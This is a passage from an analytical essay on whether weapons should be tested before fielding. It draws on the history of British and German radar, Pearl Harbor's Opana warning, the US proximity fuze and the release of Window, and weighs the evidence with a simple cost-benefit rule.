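A harder objection is that no test can reproduce war. GAO found a shortage of aerial targets and of equipment to imitate enemy electronic warfare in 1983. The British had to use flags to represent guns. Even on a well-equipped range, testers can't try a weapon against a countermeasure that the enemy hasn't invented yet.

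Defenders of testing answer that the most damaging faults were mostly much cruder than that, and that simple tests found them once someone ran the tests. *Congressional Watchdog Confirms Weapon-Testing Benefits*, published by POGO, an advocacy group that campaigns for independent testing, cites the Army's Bradley troop carrier, whose disastrous test results forced the Army to redesign its armour and fire protection. The Mark 14 torpedo may be another example, since naval officers confirmed its depth fault by firing it through a fishing net. But two weapons can't show that most of the damaging faults were of this kind, and q depends heavily on whether they were.

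## The case that organisation matters more than the machine, and early radar

Supporters of early fielding and supporters of more testing disagree about how finished a machine should be when forces receive it. A third view is that the machine's readiness matters less than the people and procedures around it. With radar, for example, whether a mark on a screen leads to a destroyed bomber depends on who reads it, whom they telephone and how soon a pilot gets an order.

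A hypothetical example shows how organisation could matter more than the machine. Suppose a radar detects 95% of raids, but its users turn only 20% of those detections into interceptions. They intercept 19% of raids, and a perfect radar would raise that to just 20%. With a worse radar that detects 80% of raids, they would intercept 48% if they turned 60% of detections into interceptions. The argument has a limit, because no organisation can act on a raid that nobody detects.

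Jon Lindsay, a political scientist who served in the US Navy, develops this view in his 2020 book *Information Technology and Military Power*. *Book Review*, introduced by Grossman, contains three scholars' assessments of it. Lindsay studies "information practice", the way people and equipment together keep an organisation's picture of the outside world accurate. He thinks the quality of this practice depends on how well a military's methods fit its problem. He calls a problem constrained if it has clear limits, such as defending an island against bombers that must cross the sea. A solution is institutionalised if it follows common rules and organic if its users improvise it.

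| | Institutionalised solution | Organic solution |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained problem | Managed practice (best) | Problematic practice (poor) |
| Unconstrained problem | Insulated practice (poor) | Adaptive practice (second best) |

Lindsay expects a good fit to break down as the enemy adapts. His example of managed practice is the Royal Air Force (RAF) in the Battle of Britain, the German air campaign against Britain in the summer and autumn of 1940. Derek Reveron, one of the reviewers, thinks this case is the most consistent with the theory and the only one of Lindsay's four that properly compares two opponents. Radar is therefore a favourable test of the third view.

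*Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) calls a technical advantage "meaningless" without an understanding of how to use it in operations. It was written for the Office of Net Assessment, the Pentagon office that compares the long-term strengths of rival militaries. The study's main example is also British radar, which was technically inferior to German radar when the war began.

### What Chain Home could and could not do

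The Air Ministry asked Robert Watson-Watt about a death ray, which he found would need far too much power. In February 1935 he and his colleague Arnold Wilkins proposed detecting aircraft by the radio waves they reflect. In a test that month, his team used a BBC transmitter to detect a bomber about eight miles away. By the end of the year the government had approved £60,000 for five coastal stations, although nobody had yet built a prototype station.

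These stations became Chain Home. *Radar Contact*, DeGering's history of radar and fighter control, describes steel transmitting towers 350 feet high and wooden receiving towers 240 feet high. The transmitter sent short pulses of radio waves over a wide area of sea, like a floodlight. An echo from an aircraft 100 miles away came back after about a thousandth of a second, and the delay gave the distance. Operators found the direction by comparing the echo's strength in different aerials. The system could eventually detect aircraft about 120 miles away.

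Height was much harder to measure. Operators compared the echo in aerials at different levels on the tower. Reflections from uneven ground distorted the result, and an estimate could be wrong by thousands of feet. A controller who trusted a low estimate might send his fighters underneath the enemy. Operators also struggled to count aircraft in a large formation. On 15 August 1940, according to DeGering, inexperienced operators in the north estimated a raid at about 30 aircraft, and the pilots who met it found more than 100.

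Chain Home often missed aircraft that flew low over the sea. The RAF filled this gap with Chain Home Low, a shorter-wavelength radar that grew out of the army's work on coastal guns, and opened the first station in December 1939. Neither system covered inland areas. Chain Home stations faced the sea, and their operators electronically suppressed echoes from behind. The Cyber and Specialist Operations Command's *80 years on from the Battle of Britain* (2020) explains that the Observer Corps had to spot and track bombers once they crossed the coast. Observers worked by eye and ear from about a thousand posts, so cloud or darkness could hide a raid that radar had followed across the Channel.

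### From the radar station to the pilot

By 1940 a report of approaching bombers, known as a plot, passed through five stages.

1. An operator at a coastal station noticed an echo, estimated its position, height and size, and reported it by telephone to Fighter Command headquarters at Stanmore, north of London.
2. Staff in the filter room there compared reports from neighbouring stations, which often placed the same formation in different positions. They discarded likely errors and combined the rest into a single track.
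3. Tellers read the track over the telephone to operations rooms around the country. Plotters wearing headsets pushed a marker across a large table map with a croupier's rake.
4. The controller of a group, which defended one region, chose which squadrons to send. Pilots at readiness had to be able to take off within five minutes.
5. A sector controller, responsible for part of the region, radioed the flight leader a course and height. He guided the fighters until their leader called "Tally-ho", meaning that he had sight of the enemy.

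The sector controller also had to know where his own fighters were. Some carried "pipsqueak", a clockwork device that made the radio transmit a signal for 14 seconds in every minute. Three ground stations took bearings on the signal to locate the aircraft.

A plot could get from the radar station through headquarters to the groups and sectors in as little as four minutes. A bomber flying at 200 miles an hour covers about 13 miles in that time, so controllers had to direct fighters to where the bombers would be. In clear daylight the controllers could be wrong by a few miles, because the pilots would probably see a large formation and correct the error themselves.

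Much of the difficulty was in passing on the information. A report on an exercise in August 1937 estimated that a sector would need one plot a minute for each raid. A teller relaying plots from five radar stations would have to speak five times as fast as each station's observer. Better radar would not have enabled the teller to speak faster, but a filter room reduced the number of plots to relay by removing duplicates.

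### Biggin Hill

The RAF started working out these procedures before it had a usable radar station. In August 1936 Henry Tizard, a chemist who chaired the government's committee on air defence, met three RAF officers and an engineer at Biggin Hill, an airfield south-east of London. He told them that Britain could detect bombers at 100 miles or more, and asked them to work out how to guide fighters to the bombers. His claim was optimistic, as the first station had only one transmitter tower the following month, and DeGering calls its first exercise with the RAF a disaster. The RAF did not take over the station for operational use until March 1937.

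Tizard suggested a simple geometric method for interception. The controller draws a line between the fighter and the bomber, measures the angle between that line and the bomber's course, and sends the fighter off at the same angle on the same side of the line. The two courses and the line form an isosceles triangle, so both aircraft fly the same distance to the point where their courses meet. If they start 40 miles apart and the angle is 60 degrees, each flies 40 miles. At equal speeds they arrive together, and a faster fighter arrives first.

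This worked well until the bombers changed course. Controllers then needed a new triangle, but the plots reached them late, so they couldn't be sure of the bombers' new heading. During one trial the station commander, Eustace Grenfell, noticed a mistake in the calculated course. He had no time to work it out again, so he estimated a correction by eye, and the pilot found the target. Tizard concluded that an experienced controller could do much of the work without formal calculation. The best controllers learned to handle up to four interceptions at once.

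According to the Office of Net Assessment study, the trials should have lasted a few months but went on for two years, because they showed that the arrangements for filtering reports, plotting tracks and assigning fighters were all inadequate. Hugh Dowding, who became head of Fighter Command in 1936, insisted that officers and scientists work side by side. During the first complete test of the system in the summer of 1939, scientists saw that plotters often lost a raid as it passed from one section to the next. They recommended that one officer have the sole job of tracking it.

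These were operational tests, and they support part of the case for testing first. The RAF could test the procedures cheaply while engineers were still building the radar, and faulty procedures would have wasted the warning from even a perfect radar set.

### Barking Creek

The trials did not reveal every problem. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain declared war, RAF fighters shot down two friendly aircraft in an incident known as the Battle of Barking Creek. *The Battle of Barking Creek* (Black, 2020) reconstructs the incident from squadron records.

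At about 6.15 that morning, a searchlight crew on the Essex coast heard an aircraft in thick fog. Dowding said in 1954 that it was a Dutch civilian aeroplane. At 6.30 the RAF sent up 12 Hurricanes to investigate. At the radar station at Canewdon, the block that suppressed echoes from behind had failed, so fighters climbing inland appeared on the screen as enemy aircraft coming in from the sea. Controllers sent more fighters to meet them, and those fighters also appeared as enemy aircraft. In the end 116 aircraft were in the air.

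Spitfire pilots from one squadron then attacked two Hurricanes from another, which were flying behind the rest of their squadron. Montagu Hulton-Harrop became the first RAF fighter pilot killed in the war. Frank Rose crash-landed and survived. A court martial acquitted the two Spitfire pilots, who had heard their flight commander order the attack. The commander claimed he had cancelled the order over the radio. Black suggests, though nobody has shown, that pipsqueak may have cut off his message, since a pilot couldn't speak on the main channel while the device was transmitting.

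The fault began in the radar, but an efficient organisation made it far worse. A slower system might have sent up one flight and waited for news, but this one quickly responded to each false echo by ordering up more fighters. Barking Creek is a good example of Lindsay's warning, quoted by Grossman, that "the technologies designed to reduce uncertainty become new sources of it".

More testing would probably have prevented the accident, though it need not have delayed the whole radar chain. According to Black, engineers should have corrected the Canewdon fault earlier in 1939. They did not discover that it was still there until a week after the shooting. Flying a friendly aircraft behind the station after the repair would probably have revealed the fault in a morning. A set to identify friendly aircraft by radio would also have helped, but its introduction was badly behind schedule.

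The RAF had nearly a year to improve before the main German attack. By then it had 30 Chain Home stations, 31 Chain Home Low stations, trained staff and a working method for identifying friendly fighters. When the Luftwaffe, the German air force, bombed radar stations in August 1940, the British made quick repairs and set up mobile replacement sets. The Luftwaffe therefore concluded that the attacks had failed and soon gave them up.

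Radar gave ample warning of the daylight raids, but victory in the battle does not show how much the system contributed. The Office of Net Assessment study also attributes the outcome partly to a German mistake. Attacks on RAF airfields might have succeeded if the Luftwaffe had not switched to London on 7 September. The switch gave the airfields time to recover and the controllers a single target to defend.

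### Night fighters without a good enough radar

The switch to night bombing that autumn counts against the third view. Fighter Command had the same telephone lines and experienced controllers, and for most of that autumn the same commander, but it could stop few of the bombers. A controller might bring a pilot within a few miles of a raid, which was close enough by day, but at night the pilot had to be within a few hundred yards to see anything.

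Tizard had predicted this soon after the Biggin Hill trials began. If radar defeated daylight raids, he reasoned, the enemy would come at night, and fighters would need their own radar to cover the last few miles. Work on airborne interception (AI) radar was well advanced when war broke out, but the sets available in the autumn of 1940 had too little range and could not distinguish targets well enough. According to the Office of Net Assessment study, the RAF had 100 aircraft in the air during a raid on Birmingham in mid-November, but the Germans lost only one aircraft, in an accident.

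In January 1941 the RAF flew 198 sorties, or individual flights, for each German aircraft it shot down at night. It then introduced ground-controlled interception (GCI), which used a radar with a rotating aerial and a round screen that showed aircraft as if on a map. One controller could watch the bomber and the fighter on the same screen and talk the pilot into position without waiting for the filter room. An improved airborne radar, AI Mark IV, followed in April. Sorties per aircraft shot down fell to 47. British defences shot down 435 German night raiders in 1941, 357 of them from April onwards, including 102 in May.

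These figures show that organisation alone had not been enough, but not how much the new ground radar, the better airborne set and the new techniques for controllers each contributed, because all three came into use within a few months of each other. The study credits the new system with ending the Blitz, the night bombing of British cities, but Germany was also moving bombers east to invade the Soviet Union in June 1941.

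The early airborne sets were immature, but fielding them probably did little harm because the RAF had no good alternative to give up. Anti-aircraft gunners were firing more than 6,000 shells for each aircraft they destroyed that autumn. In the fielding rule, this means h, the monthly harm from a fault, was low.

### Better radar in Germany

Germany comes closest to the reverse case, with good machines and poor arrangements for using them. In 1939 it had the widest variety of radar sets in the world, and they were sturdier than British sets and better at telling nearby targets apart. Its early-warning radar, Freya, could detect aircraft about 100 kilometres away. But the Luftwaffe treated radar as a way to save on ground observers and connected the sets to the observers' existing communications, which were too slow and carried too little information. Each air district defended its own targets,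 and no filter room combined the districts' reports.

Rivalry between the services made this worse. The German navy kept its excellent air-warning radar secret from the Luftwaffe until a demonstration in July 1938. To protect the secret, it sent some ships out without manuals or circuit diagrams. When the radar on the warship *Graf Spee* failed in October 1939, the crew needed a week to repair it.

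On the second day of the war, German radar detected British bombers heading for the port of Wilhelmshaven, but the fighters were only taking off as the bombers turned for home. German leaders still took the detection as proof that their radar was good enough. When the British returned on 18 December, the Germans acted on the warning in time, and only 10 of the 24 bombers got home. The Germans had greatly improved their results in three and a half months without waiting for a new generation of radar.

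Organisation alone doesn't explain Fighter Command's success, because the two air forces had different jobs. In his chapter on the battle, *Strategic and Organizational Conditions for Success*, Lindsay argues that Britain faced a well-constrained problem, while Germany was trying to bomb another country into giving in, which is inherently harder. German planners had also prepared mainly for attack and had less reason to build a national defence system.

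A comparison within Britain avoids that difficulty. The army had its own radar for aiming anti-aircraft guns at the same bombers. The War Office did not want scientists to start their own projects, work closely with officers or advise on how to use the equipment. Nobody had worked out how to connect the radar to the guns, so crews had to improvise links during the first month of the Battle of Britain. A group under the physicist Patrick Blackett later devised a way to plot the radar readings and smooth them into a track that gunners could use. But the first gun-laying set was also poor because it could not measure a target's elevation. The army had neglected both the radar and the procedures, and its attitude to scientists may explain both failures.

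### Opana

At 7.02 a.m. on 7 December 1941, two American privates using an SCR-270 mobile radar at Opana, on the northern tip of the Hawaiian island of Oahu, detected the Japanese aircraft on their way to Pearl Harbor. The aircraft were near the limit of the radar's range of about 150 miles. The privates reported them to the information centre at Fort Shafter and tracked them until 7.40, when they lost them near the island.

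The information centre should have plotted the raid and directed fighters against it. However, spare parts were short, so the radars normally ran only from 4 to 7 a.m., and most of the centre's staff had gone to breakfast. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Kermit Tyler, was a fighter pilot who had been in the centre once before. He knew American B-17 bombers were due from San Francisco that morning, assumed the radar had detected them, and told the operators not to worry.

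Tyler had almost no way of checking the radar report. There was no equipment to identify friendly aircraft, and the army had set up neither approach lanes nor a system for reporting aircraft movements. No fighter controller was on duty. Calling the fighter base might have achieved little, because the army's alert level did not allow aircraft to take off quickly. DeGering judges the episode "more of a failure of organization than of technology", and it is strong evidence for the third view, since the set worked and its operators read it correctly. A single full exercise, from radar set to fighter, could have exposed most of these gaps, whereas more tests of the radar would have changed nothing. Two officers had returned to Hawaii only three days earlier after watching such an exercise on the mainland.

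General Hap Arnold, head of the US Army's air arm, recommended in November 1940 that the United States copy British radar and stop making one of its own sets. According to DeGering, the success of the RAF's network gave American airmen the false impression that their equipment was inadequate, when the larger problem was untrained operators. The airmen were right about one British machine, the new GCI radar, which American engineers could not match by modifying their own sets. But even with a better set, the operators at Opana would have been reporting to a nearly empty room.

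### Four years of peace

Britain had worked on radar for four and a half years before the war and had almost another year before the Luftwaffe's main attack, so a critic can fairly call this weak evidence for wartime haste. Some of the preparation dated from the First World War, when the British organised a defence against German bombers. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World’s First Integrated Air Defense System* points out that the RAF then took nearly two decades to create Fighter Command, a dedicated organisation for air defence.

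The objection is right about the daytime system. In August 1940 nobody yet knew whether it could withstand a large raid, but its users had practised with it for years. The British did hurry the decision to build. They ordered stations before they had a prototype, and accepted an old-fashioned design because it could be ready soon. That fits Watson-Watt's advice to issue the third best. But the RAF used the time it gained for trials, so the case gives little support for skipping them to save time.

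Night fighting is better evidence for haste. The RAF first tried GCI sets in combat during the winter of 1940–41, and within about six months of the Birmingham raid it needed only a quarter as many sorties for each success as it had in January. But its organisation already had controllers, radios and a habit of working with scientists, and a force without those would probably have taken longer to improve.

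The US Navy had to build much of its organisation for using radar during the war. Between August and November 1942 it suffered heavy losses in five major night battles around Guadalcanal, although more of its ships had radar than Japan's did and its radar was better. Its ships often fired an effective first salvo, but their officers had no good way to combine radar reports with the other information they were receiving. In January 1943 the navy adopted the combat information center, a place aboard ship where sailors combined all the reports, and six months later it published full instructions for using it. At Surigao Strait in October 1944, American commanders with such centers decisively beat a Japanese force at night.

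About 11 months passed between the first of the Guadalcanal battles and the published instructions, so a fix can evidently take a long time even when the hardware is sound. Trials of the radar alone would have been little help to the captains off Guadalcanal, who needed to know which of the ships around them were Japanese. The prototype of the navy's first production design had already done well at sea in January 1939, when it ran almost continuously, withstood the shock of gunfire and detected aircraft up to 48 miles away.

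## Whether testing costs time: the proximity fuze

Supporters of early fielding assume that tests keep a weapon from its users for months. This delay is T in the fielding rule, and if T is close to zero, skipping the tests gains little. The history of the proximity fuze, a small radio set that bursts an anti-aircraft shell near its target, has evidence for both sides. The US Navy brought in a manufacturer when barely half the fuzes in a trial had worked, which looks like a gamble on an unfinished weapon. But the developers fired huge numbers of fuzes and parts from guns, dug them up to see what had broken, and tested samples of each day's output. American work began in August 1940, and shells with the new fuze first brought down an aircraft in January 1943.

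### How the fuze worked

A fuze is the part of a shell that sets off the explosive. A contact fuze works only if the shell hits the aircraft. A time fuze bursts the shell a set number of seconds after firing, so the crew has to predict how long the shell will take to arrive. Van Allen, who worked on the project as a young physicist, puts the typical error in range at 700 feet or more in *My Life at APL*, far too much for the shell to do any damage.

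A proximity fuze needs no prediction of range. *APL and the VT Fuze* (1962), a history from the laboratory that developed it, describes the sequence:

1. A transmitter in the shell's nose sends out continuous radio waves.
2. An aircraft reflects some of them. Because the shell and the aircraft are moving relative to each other, the reflected waves return at a slightly different frequency.
3. The outgoing and returning waves combine to make a slow "ripple", which grows stronger as the shell gets closer.
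4. At about 70 feet, the amplified ripple is strong enough to trip a thyratron, a tube that acts as an electronic switch.
5. The switch releases a stored electric charge into a detonator, which sets off the shell.

A bursting shell throws most of its fragments sideways, so the engineers used the shell's body as the antenna, which made the fuze most sensitive to the side and least sensitive straight ahead.

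The circuit was fairly simple, and the British already had one that could detect an aircraft. The hard part was building a fuze that could survive being fired from a gun. A shell accelerated to about 2,600 feet a second within the length of the barrel, and the force on its contents reached about 20,000 times gravity, so a one-gram part pressed on its support like a 20-kilogram weight. The barrel also spun the shell at several hundred revolutions a second. Transistors did not yet exist, so the radio needed glass vacuum tubes with fine tungsten filaments. A broken filament made the shell a dud, and a vibrating one could produce a ripple like a target's and burst the shell early. According to the Naval Historical Center's *Radio Proximity (VT) Fuzes*, a collection of wartime and post-war technical reports, the British thought nobody could make such a fuze strong enough for a gun during the war.

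The battery had to survive the same shock. The first model used dry cells, which were bulky enough to limit the fuze to the Navy's 5-inch shells. A later "reserve" battery stayed inert until the shell was fired. It kept its liquid in a glass capsule. The shock of firing broke the capsule, and the shell's spin spread the liquid between the plates.

A dud only wasted a shell, but a fuze that detonated too soon could kill the gun crew. The first model had switches that connected the battery only when the shock of firing closed them, and an electrical delay while the tubes settled. It also had a clockwork device that blocked detonation for 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, by which time the shell was roughly 800 to 1,300 feet away. Later models replaced the clockwork with a tiny switch full of mercury, which short-circuited the detonator. The shell's spin forced the mercury through a porous wall into an empty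 outer chamber, removing the short circuit. Inspectors spun samples to time the flow, handled them roughly and X-rayed them. The developers allowed no more than one burst at the muzzle in a million rounds.

### Section T

In the summer of 1940 the US government set up the National Defense Research Committee to put civilian scientists to work on weapons. The committee assigned the fuze to Section T, a group under the physicist Merle Tuve at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. In 1942 the group became the Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) of Johns Hopkins University. Tuve's attitude was close to Watson-Watt's. NavWeaps, a website on naval weapons, lists the rules he gave his staff, including "Shoot at an 80 percent job; we can't afford perfection." Another was to save time, not money.

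The first tests were crude. The staff set small tubes made for hearing aids in blocks and dropped them on concrete or armour plate. Many survived, so in early 1941 the group built a gun out of gas pipe, set it up in a farmyard and fired it straight up. The projectiles fell back nearby, where staff could dig them up and see which parts had failed. Porter's *Recollections on the Development of Radio-Controlled Proximity Fuzes* describes finding the impact holes and using posthole diggers. It also explains that the group measured the force of firing by putting a soft copper ball under a steel cylinder inside the shell and seeing how flat the ball became.

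Around the end of April 1941, listeners on the ground heard a transmitter working throughout its flight. By September a complete fuze had worked at the end of its trajectory, but many shells burst early in the first full trials in 5-inch shells, at the Navy's proving ground in Dahlgren, Virginia. Engineers suspected a tube whose two filaments vibrated and produced a signal in the same range as a real target's, so they replaced it with a single-filament tube.

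On 29 January 1942, 52% of a batch of proximity fuzes worked after a five-mile flight, bursting as they neared the water. The Navy had wanted about half to work before bringing in a manufacturer, and it now told the Crosley Corporation to start pilot production. Howeth (1963) argues in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* that even this low rate promised far better protection than filling the sky with time-fuzed shells.

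The fuze therefore had to burst as intended only about half the time, but it could burst at the muzzle no more than once in a million rounds. That difference makes sense under the fielding rule, because h, the harm from a fault, was small for a dud and very large for an explosion beside the gun. The 48% failure rate was also known in advance, so crews would not first discover it in battle.

### Buying time with money

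Section T developed the fuze's parts in parallel. Van Allen recalls that engineers working on the batteries assumed the tubes would succeed, and vice versa. Berl, in *In Defense of Freedom*, adds that tube makers were setting up assembly lines while the laboratory was still testing hand-built samples.

This was wasteful, as Tuve explained in a letter of September 1944. His group had five companies start work on rugged tubes between 1940 and 1942, and all five designs survived firing. One company spent heavily for two years and never got beyond laboratory quantities. Another made two million tubes of such uneven quality that the group set them aside. A third could not make more than 20,000 a day because its design was hard to produce quickly. By the time he wrote, one company was making 260,000 a day and had become the main supplier. Nobody could have known in 1940 which company that would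 be, and trying the five in turn would have taken years.

The Navy took a similar risk with its first production contract, worth $85 million. Allard, in *The Development of the Radio Proximity Fuze*, credits the speed partly to giving one group authority over everything from research to quality control, and to letting the people who understood the technical problems spend money. In September 1941 Tuve demanded that experienced officers give his civilians "constant and unsolicited" advice, because the civilians could not be expected to foresee every difficulty of using a weapon at sea. Commander William Parsons, a naval ordnance officer, did much of the advising.

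Testing continued alongside production. According to Porter, the laboratory at its peak often fired and recovered more than 600 rounds a day, and its record was 785 fired and 770 recovered. After each test, engineers examined the remains, telephoned changes to the Crosley factory, and received and fired a new batch. This cycle took two days, so L was a matter of days for any fault that appeared on the range, such as brittle glass in a new lot of tubes. Kolakowski, in *Naval Proving Ground at Dahlgren and the Hidden History*, reports that 1.8 million (about 8%) of the 22 million fuzes made during the war went to testing.

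### The Cleveland trial

In April 1942 the developers fired at a full-size aircraft target hanging from a balloon. The last essential part, the clockwork safety device, was not satisfactory until the middle of the year. On 12 August the new cruiser USS *Cleveland* fired the fuzes at radio-controlled drones over Chesapeake Bay.

This was an operational test. About a tenth of the gun crews had experience, and the rest were new recruits on their first ship. The controllers put the drones through every evasive manoeuvre they could. Howeth, who was aboard, says the ship destroyed all three available drones on the first day with four bursts. Porter remembers more drones, including one that failed at launch, and kills on both days, with fewer than a dozen fuzes used. Both men agree that the trial ended early because no drones were left. The sample was small and the drones dropped no bombs on the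 ship, but the result was clear enough to start full production in September.

The trial therefore took place within weeks of the last missing part arriving. Skipping it might have brought the fuze into service a month or two earlier, although the firing itself was scheduled for only two days. The earlier gun tests saved far more time than they took, because the engineers could not have found the faulty filaments or the weak glass without them.

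Even a month can matter if b, the monthly gain from a working weapon, is large enough. Porter recalls Parsons telling him that delay meant losing the equivalent of a battleship every three months, a cruiser every month and 150 lives a day. These figures are hard to believe. At that rate the US Navy would have lost 60 battleships and cruisers in its 45 months of war. The US Navy's *Antiaircraft Action Summary* (1945) counts 115 naval vessels of all kinds sunk by enemy aircraft, about 33 of them destroyer size or larger. Parsons may have been counting damaged ships, or trying to raise morale. His estimate shows how people inside a programme can overstate b, even when the programme is good.

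### Into combat

By October 1942 workers were making 500 fuzes a day for shipment to a naval depot in California, which fitted them to shells. The Navy flew a tenth of each day's consignment back across the country to Dahlgren for test firing. When about 5,000 rounds had accumulated, it rushed them to the South Pacific. Parsons went too, with Van Allen and two other APL scientists, whom the Navy had made junior officers so that they could teach gunnery officers, some of them reluctant, to use the new shells.

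On 5 January 1943 Japanese bombers attacked a group of American warships near Guadalcanal. Parsons was aboard the cruiser USS *Helena*, which, according to Howeth, shot down a dive bomber with its second salvo of the new shells.

The fuze still had serious faults. Its dry batteries lost power after several months in hot ships and depots, and Van Allen traced an excessive number of duds to them during his first tour, which ended in August 1943. He persuaded the Navy to fly out fresh batteries and arrived with the first load in March 1944. Fuzes with the reserve battery were ready for the fleet around May. Fixing the problem therefore took between seven and fourteen months, even with one of the developers there to diagnose it.

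This delay is good evidence for early fielding, because more testing would not have revealed anything new. The developers already knew that dry cells had a short life aboard ship and were testing the replacement in February 1942. Waiting for it would have kept the fuze out of the fleet until 1944, and the Navy credited the fuze with shooting down 61 aircraft in 1943 alone. Crews whose batteries died could also fall back on the old fuzes. Only a quarter of the 5-inch anti-aircraft shells the Navy fired in 1943 had the new fuze, so crews still had the old kind and the training to use it.

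Another fault supports the case for testing. When gunners fired low at torpedo aircraft, reflections from the waves could burst the shell early or keep the fuze from arming. The Navy did not receive a corrected circuit until May 1944. Firing a few dozen shells low over a rough sea would probably have revealed the problem in 1942, especially since the developers had used the water's surface to set off fuzes in their trials.

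Tests could also mislead. Engineers checked the safety device for a British version of the fuze by spinning it faster than the real shell would, and it passed. They discovered only later that it did not work at the shell's true spin. At the end of the war, damp was still ruining fuzes stored in the tropics, and laboratory tests could not show for certain how a batch would perform in service.

Testing caused little delay because the makers could afford to destroy fuzes in large numbers. The early fuzes cost $732 each and the last ones $18. The Bureau of Ordnance, which sponsored this work, had sent its far more expensive Mark 14 torpedo to war almost untested. Testing during production would be much harder for a project with less money, or with a weapon that is hard to recover after firing.

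### How well it worked at sea

The Navy's 1945 summary gives the number of 5-inch shells that ships fired for each aircraft they shot down.

| Period | Time fuze | Proximity fuze | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 508 | 155 | 3.3 |
| 1944 | 1,157 | 421 | 2.7 |
| 1945 | 627 | 366 | 1.7 |
| Whole war | 654 | 340 | 1.9 |

According to the same summary, the new fuze was about three times as effective. The figures for 1943 and 1944 roughly support this, but the total for the war does not. Even without 1942, when ships used only time fuzes in combat, the ratio rises only to 2.2. Before the fuze existed, its developers had hoped it would make a hit about ten times as likely.

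These numbers are not directly comparable. The fast carrier force had the best radar and opened fire at extreme range with a high proportion of proximity fuzes, which would have used many shells for each success. As the war went on, ships also fired at more targets at night, when time fuzes performed especially poorly. Admiral Arleigh Burke, quoted by HistoryNet, recalled that they "only brought down a plane at night by accident".

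It was also hard to tell which gun had shot down an aircraft, because several ships and several kinds of gun were usually firing at once. According to the summary, 3-inch guns, which had no proximity fuze until 1944, did slightly better over the whole war than 5-inch guns with it. The Navy dismissed that result as poor reporting by ships, but the figures for the fuze came from the same reports. Van Allen watched a heavy air attack from the bridge of the battleship *Washington* and could not point to a single aircraft that he was certain a proximity-fuzed shell had brought down. In action reports, he later found many cases of gunnery officers crediting the fuze with hits, but he found it very hard to reach an objective overall figure. He still thought it reasonable to claim that the fuze had saved several warships and hundreds, perhaps thousands, of lives.

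The fuze clearly helped, and a twofold or threefold gain is large for one component. But shells with the fuze accounted for only 15% of the aircraft that the Navy's guns shot down, compared with 33% for the 40 mm gun, which used ordinary contact fuzes.

### Flying bombs and the Ardennes

The fuze's best-known success on land came in the summer of 1944, against the thousands of V-1 flying bombs that Germany launched at London. Naval Gazing's *The Proximity Fuze Part 2* (2020) reports that the coastal guns destroyed 17% of the V-1s in June and 74% in late August. Howeth reports that the share destroyed, among those engaged, rose from 24% to 79%. On the last day of large attacks, only 4 of 104 bombs reached their target.

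However, the fuze arrived alongside other changes. In July the British moved the guns from near London to the coast, where they had a clearer field of fire, and the guns also received better radar and aiming computers. As with the improvement in British night fighting in 1941, the changes came too close together for anyone to tell how much each one helped. The V-1 was also easier to hit than a piloted aircraft in one respect, because it flew straight. No gun of the time could hit a V-2 rocket, which fell faster than sound, so Kolakowski is wrong to credit the fuze with stopping V-2s as well.

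The fuze's other famous use was in the Battle of the Bulge, the German offensive in the Ardennes that began on 16 December 1944. Against soldiers, the fuze made shells burst above the ground and spray fragments down into trenches and foxholes. Ordinary time fuzes could do this too, but less reliably. General George Patton wrote that the fuze had "won the Battle of the Bulge for us", and reported that a single bombardment had killed 702 Germans trying to cross a river.

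According to Naval Gazing, the US Army's official history found that the artillery made only limited use of the fuze before January, mostly where poor visibility made timed fire impractical. Patton may have been right about the river crossing but wrong about the battle. The Germans had failed to reach their objectives by January, and a fuze used so little until then cannot have been the main reason they failed.

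### Holding the fuze back

The artillery used the fuze so late because the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the joint American and British command, had banned it wherever the enemy might pick up a dud and learn to jam or copy it. They allowed it at sea, where duds sank. They started in the Pacific because they thought Germany was more likely than Japan to have equipment that could detect and jam the fuze's signals. They delayed its introduction in the Atlantic and Mediterranean by about six months and used the time to learn from the Pacific ships.

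The chiefs first relaxed the ban for the defence against V-1s, where coastal guns could fire over the water. They planned to release the fuze for general use on Christmas Day 1944, but the Germans attacked nine days earlier. The chiefs then released it at once for anti-aircraft guns and two days later for artillery. Allen recounts that Colonel George Axelson, an artillery commander near Monschau, fired the new shells over attacking Germans without waiting for permission, and the assault collapsed.

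The ban kept a better shell from the Allied armies in Italy and France for some months. The first fuze small enough for field artillery went into production in September 1943, initially for anti-aircraft guns, so the delay on land was at most about 15 months. It was probably shorter, since the howitzer versions came later and the factories needed time to build up stocks. The army used some of the wait for trials. In 1944, at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, it fired the fuzes over pine boards placed in shallow holes to represent soldiers, and about 80% of the fuzes worked.

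In return, the ban protected Allied aircraft and the fuze itself. A German copy would have been most dangerous to the bombers over Germany, which already faced heavy fire from guns with time fuzes. Jamming was also a worry, and the developers admitted after the war that the army's fuzes were still too vulnerable to countermeasures. The Germans neither copied nor jammed the fuze. NavWeaps states that they recovered some duds but could not copy them before the war ended.

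That outcome is weak evidence for the ban. According to the Navy's summary, German engineers knew the principle but could not have produced the fuze, which suggests the chiefs could safely have released it earlier. But an enemy can jam a radio fuze without being able to mass-produce one, and with an extra year the Germans might have learned to jam it.

### Window

Britain faced a similar choice with Window, strips of metallised paper that reflected radio waves. Bombers dropped clouds of them to fill German radar screens with false echoes. Scientists developed the idea in 1942, and trials had shown by early 1943 that it would work well, according to Spartacus Educational's *Metallised Strips*. Bombers first used it over Hamburg in late July 1943.

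The delay came mainly from a dispute over Window's risks, not from doubts about its reliability. Arthur Harris, who led the RAF's bombers, wanted Window to protect his crews. Sholto Douglas, who had led its fighters, objected that the Germans would use it to blind British radar. According to The History Man at Large (2011), a history blog, the dispute went to the War Cabinet, which decided that the risks outweighed the benefits. Harris kept asking. By the spring of 1943 he could argue that most German bombers were in Russia, that few were raiding Britain, and that many more British bombers were flying to Germany than a year before. The government agreed on 15 July.

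The fielding rule deals with a weapon's faults, not an enemy's response, so it does not cover this kind of decision. Suppose the enemy needs a fixed time to copy a weapon after first seeing it. Using the weapon one month earlier brings one more month of benefit, b, but also gives the enemy one more month with the copy before the war ends, which does harm k. Holding the weapon back makes sense while k is larger than b. If the war will end before the enemy can finish a copy, k is zero and there is no reason to wait.

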